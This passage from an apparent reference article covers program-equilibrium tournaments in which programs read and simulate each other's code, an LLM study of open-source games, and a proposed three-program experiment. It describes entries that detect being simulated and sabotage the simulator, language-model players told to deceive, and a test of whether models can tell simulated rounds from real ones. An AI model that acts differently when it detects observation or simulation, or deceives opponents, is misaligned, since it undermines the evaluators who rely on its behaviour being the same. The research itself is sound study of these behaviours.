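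c⁴(20c + 100(1−c)) = c⁴(100 − 80c).

This rises with c all the way to 1, so he does best with a robot that always cooperates. Three runs would be too few. So unpredictable randomness doesn't rule out cooperation between programs, but they may need several samples where one exact prediction would have been enough.

### Tournaments between pairs of programs

Programmers have tested some of these ideas in tournaments, always with two programs per game. Oesterheld and Filan discussed two of these tournaments on AXRP. Alex Mennen ran the earlier one on LessWrong in 2013. It had 21 entries, and each game was a single prisoner's dilemma. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose. A program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had defected.

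Many entries ran their opponents' code, and several used timers to abandon slow simulations. Yet the top three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, and the winner mostly defected. Luck mattered a lot because each pair met only once. In 100 reruns, the best average score went to a program that cooperated with unconditional cooperators and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. Its author hoped that any program that simulated it twice would run out of time. A slow defector like this is the obvious threat to any group that relies on time limits.

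Eleven programs entered a second LessWrong tournament, held in 2014, in which each match was a prisoner's dilemma repeated 100 times. Most of the successful programs simulated later rounds to see whether the opponent would punish a defection. These simulations could stop without a random grounding step because each one moved closer to a known last round. But knowing the last round also gave programs a reason to defect just before the end, and many did. One of the joint winners limited its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that programs simulating it wouldn't time out.

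The organiser of a later contest posted its rules and results in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, where users could bet on the winner. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, and a program that took more than a second was disqualified from the whole tournament. Of the 62 submissions, 42 passed the checks, and many of the others failed because of syntax errors.

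The winner scored 85 points, just above the 84 that each program would have earned if all had cooperated. It ran the opponent's code for the current game and then for the next two, assuming that it had itself defected in between. If the opponent cooperated first and then defected twice, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected, so it could exploit unconditional cooperators, which a FairBot can't do. To avoid an endless regress, it showed the simulated opponent the code of tit for tat instead of its own.

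The winner also dealt with a flaw in the tournament software. The organiser's simulation function ran programs slightly differently from the real games, and some entries could detect the difference. One entry shut down the tournament whenever it detected a simulation, and the program simulating it lost its place. The winner avoided detection by building its own copy of the code that ran the real games.

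Filan's own entry came third. He told AXRP that simple text tricks were better than nothing for players who couldn't fit anything smarter into the limit. Some entries cooperated only with chosen programs, which inflated the leaders' scores. The winner analyzed the results and found that removing those points wouldn't have changed the top five.

The rules for a sequel gave programs a simulation function with an adjustable time limit. A program that took more than a second would get nothing for that game but stay in the tournament. But a participant told Manifold that simulations of even simple programs regularly took more than 200 milliseconds. The new software ran each simulation as a separate process, which hid the simulation better but made it far slower.

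### Language models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Newer models would probably do better. The models were significantly less accurate on programs that use random numbers, which include every program with a grounding probability.

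They then had the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs for pairs of players. In each of ten stages, the two programs played a ten-round game, and then each player could read the other's latest code and write a new program. They repeated this ten times for each pairing, in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where players collect coins on a grid. Some players had instructions to maximise their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive players tried more often to exploit their opponents, but didn't score substantially higher.

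The programs came to parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. This suggests that language models can take part in program games, but it doesn't test the theory of simulation in groups.

### A first test with three programs

A limited search found no trial in which three or more programs simulate one another in the same game. A useful first test could be small. The design and predictions given here are original to this reference. Three programs play the public goods game with m = 0.4 and ε = 0.1 a thousand times under each scheme, and a referee stops any program that needs more than a million runs. To test the effect of mistakes, the referee changes 1 percent of contributions to Keep. The programs with shared time steps punish permanently.

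| Scheme | Programs that finish | Mean simulations per program, without a limit | Programs that contribute when there are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate both others, independent coins | 11% | Infinite | – |
| Simulate one other at random | All | 9 | 91% |
| Shared time steps, no stored results | 65% | Infinite | – |
| Shared time steps, stored results | All | 27 | 78% |

The referee could then replace one program with one that always defects and turn off the mistakes. Each of the other two should keep its unit in 82 percent of games with random targets and in 90 percent of games with shared time steps.

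This would mostly check the arithmetic and the software. Replacing the policies with language models would test the assumptions. Running each simulated round twice with the same seed would show how often the answers differ. Comparing simulated moves with real ones would show whether the models can tell a simulated round from a real one.

Finally, the organisers could let people or language models submit any program they liked and reward each entrant for their own program's score. Twenty entries would give 1,140 groups of three, enough to see whether programs that run slowly, free-ride or detect simulations score higher than the conditional cooperators.
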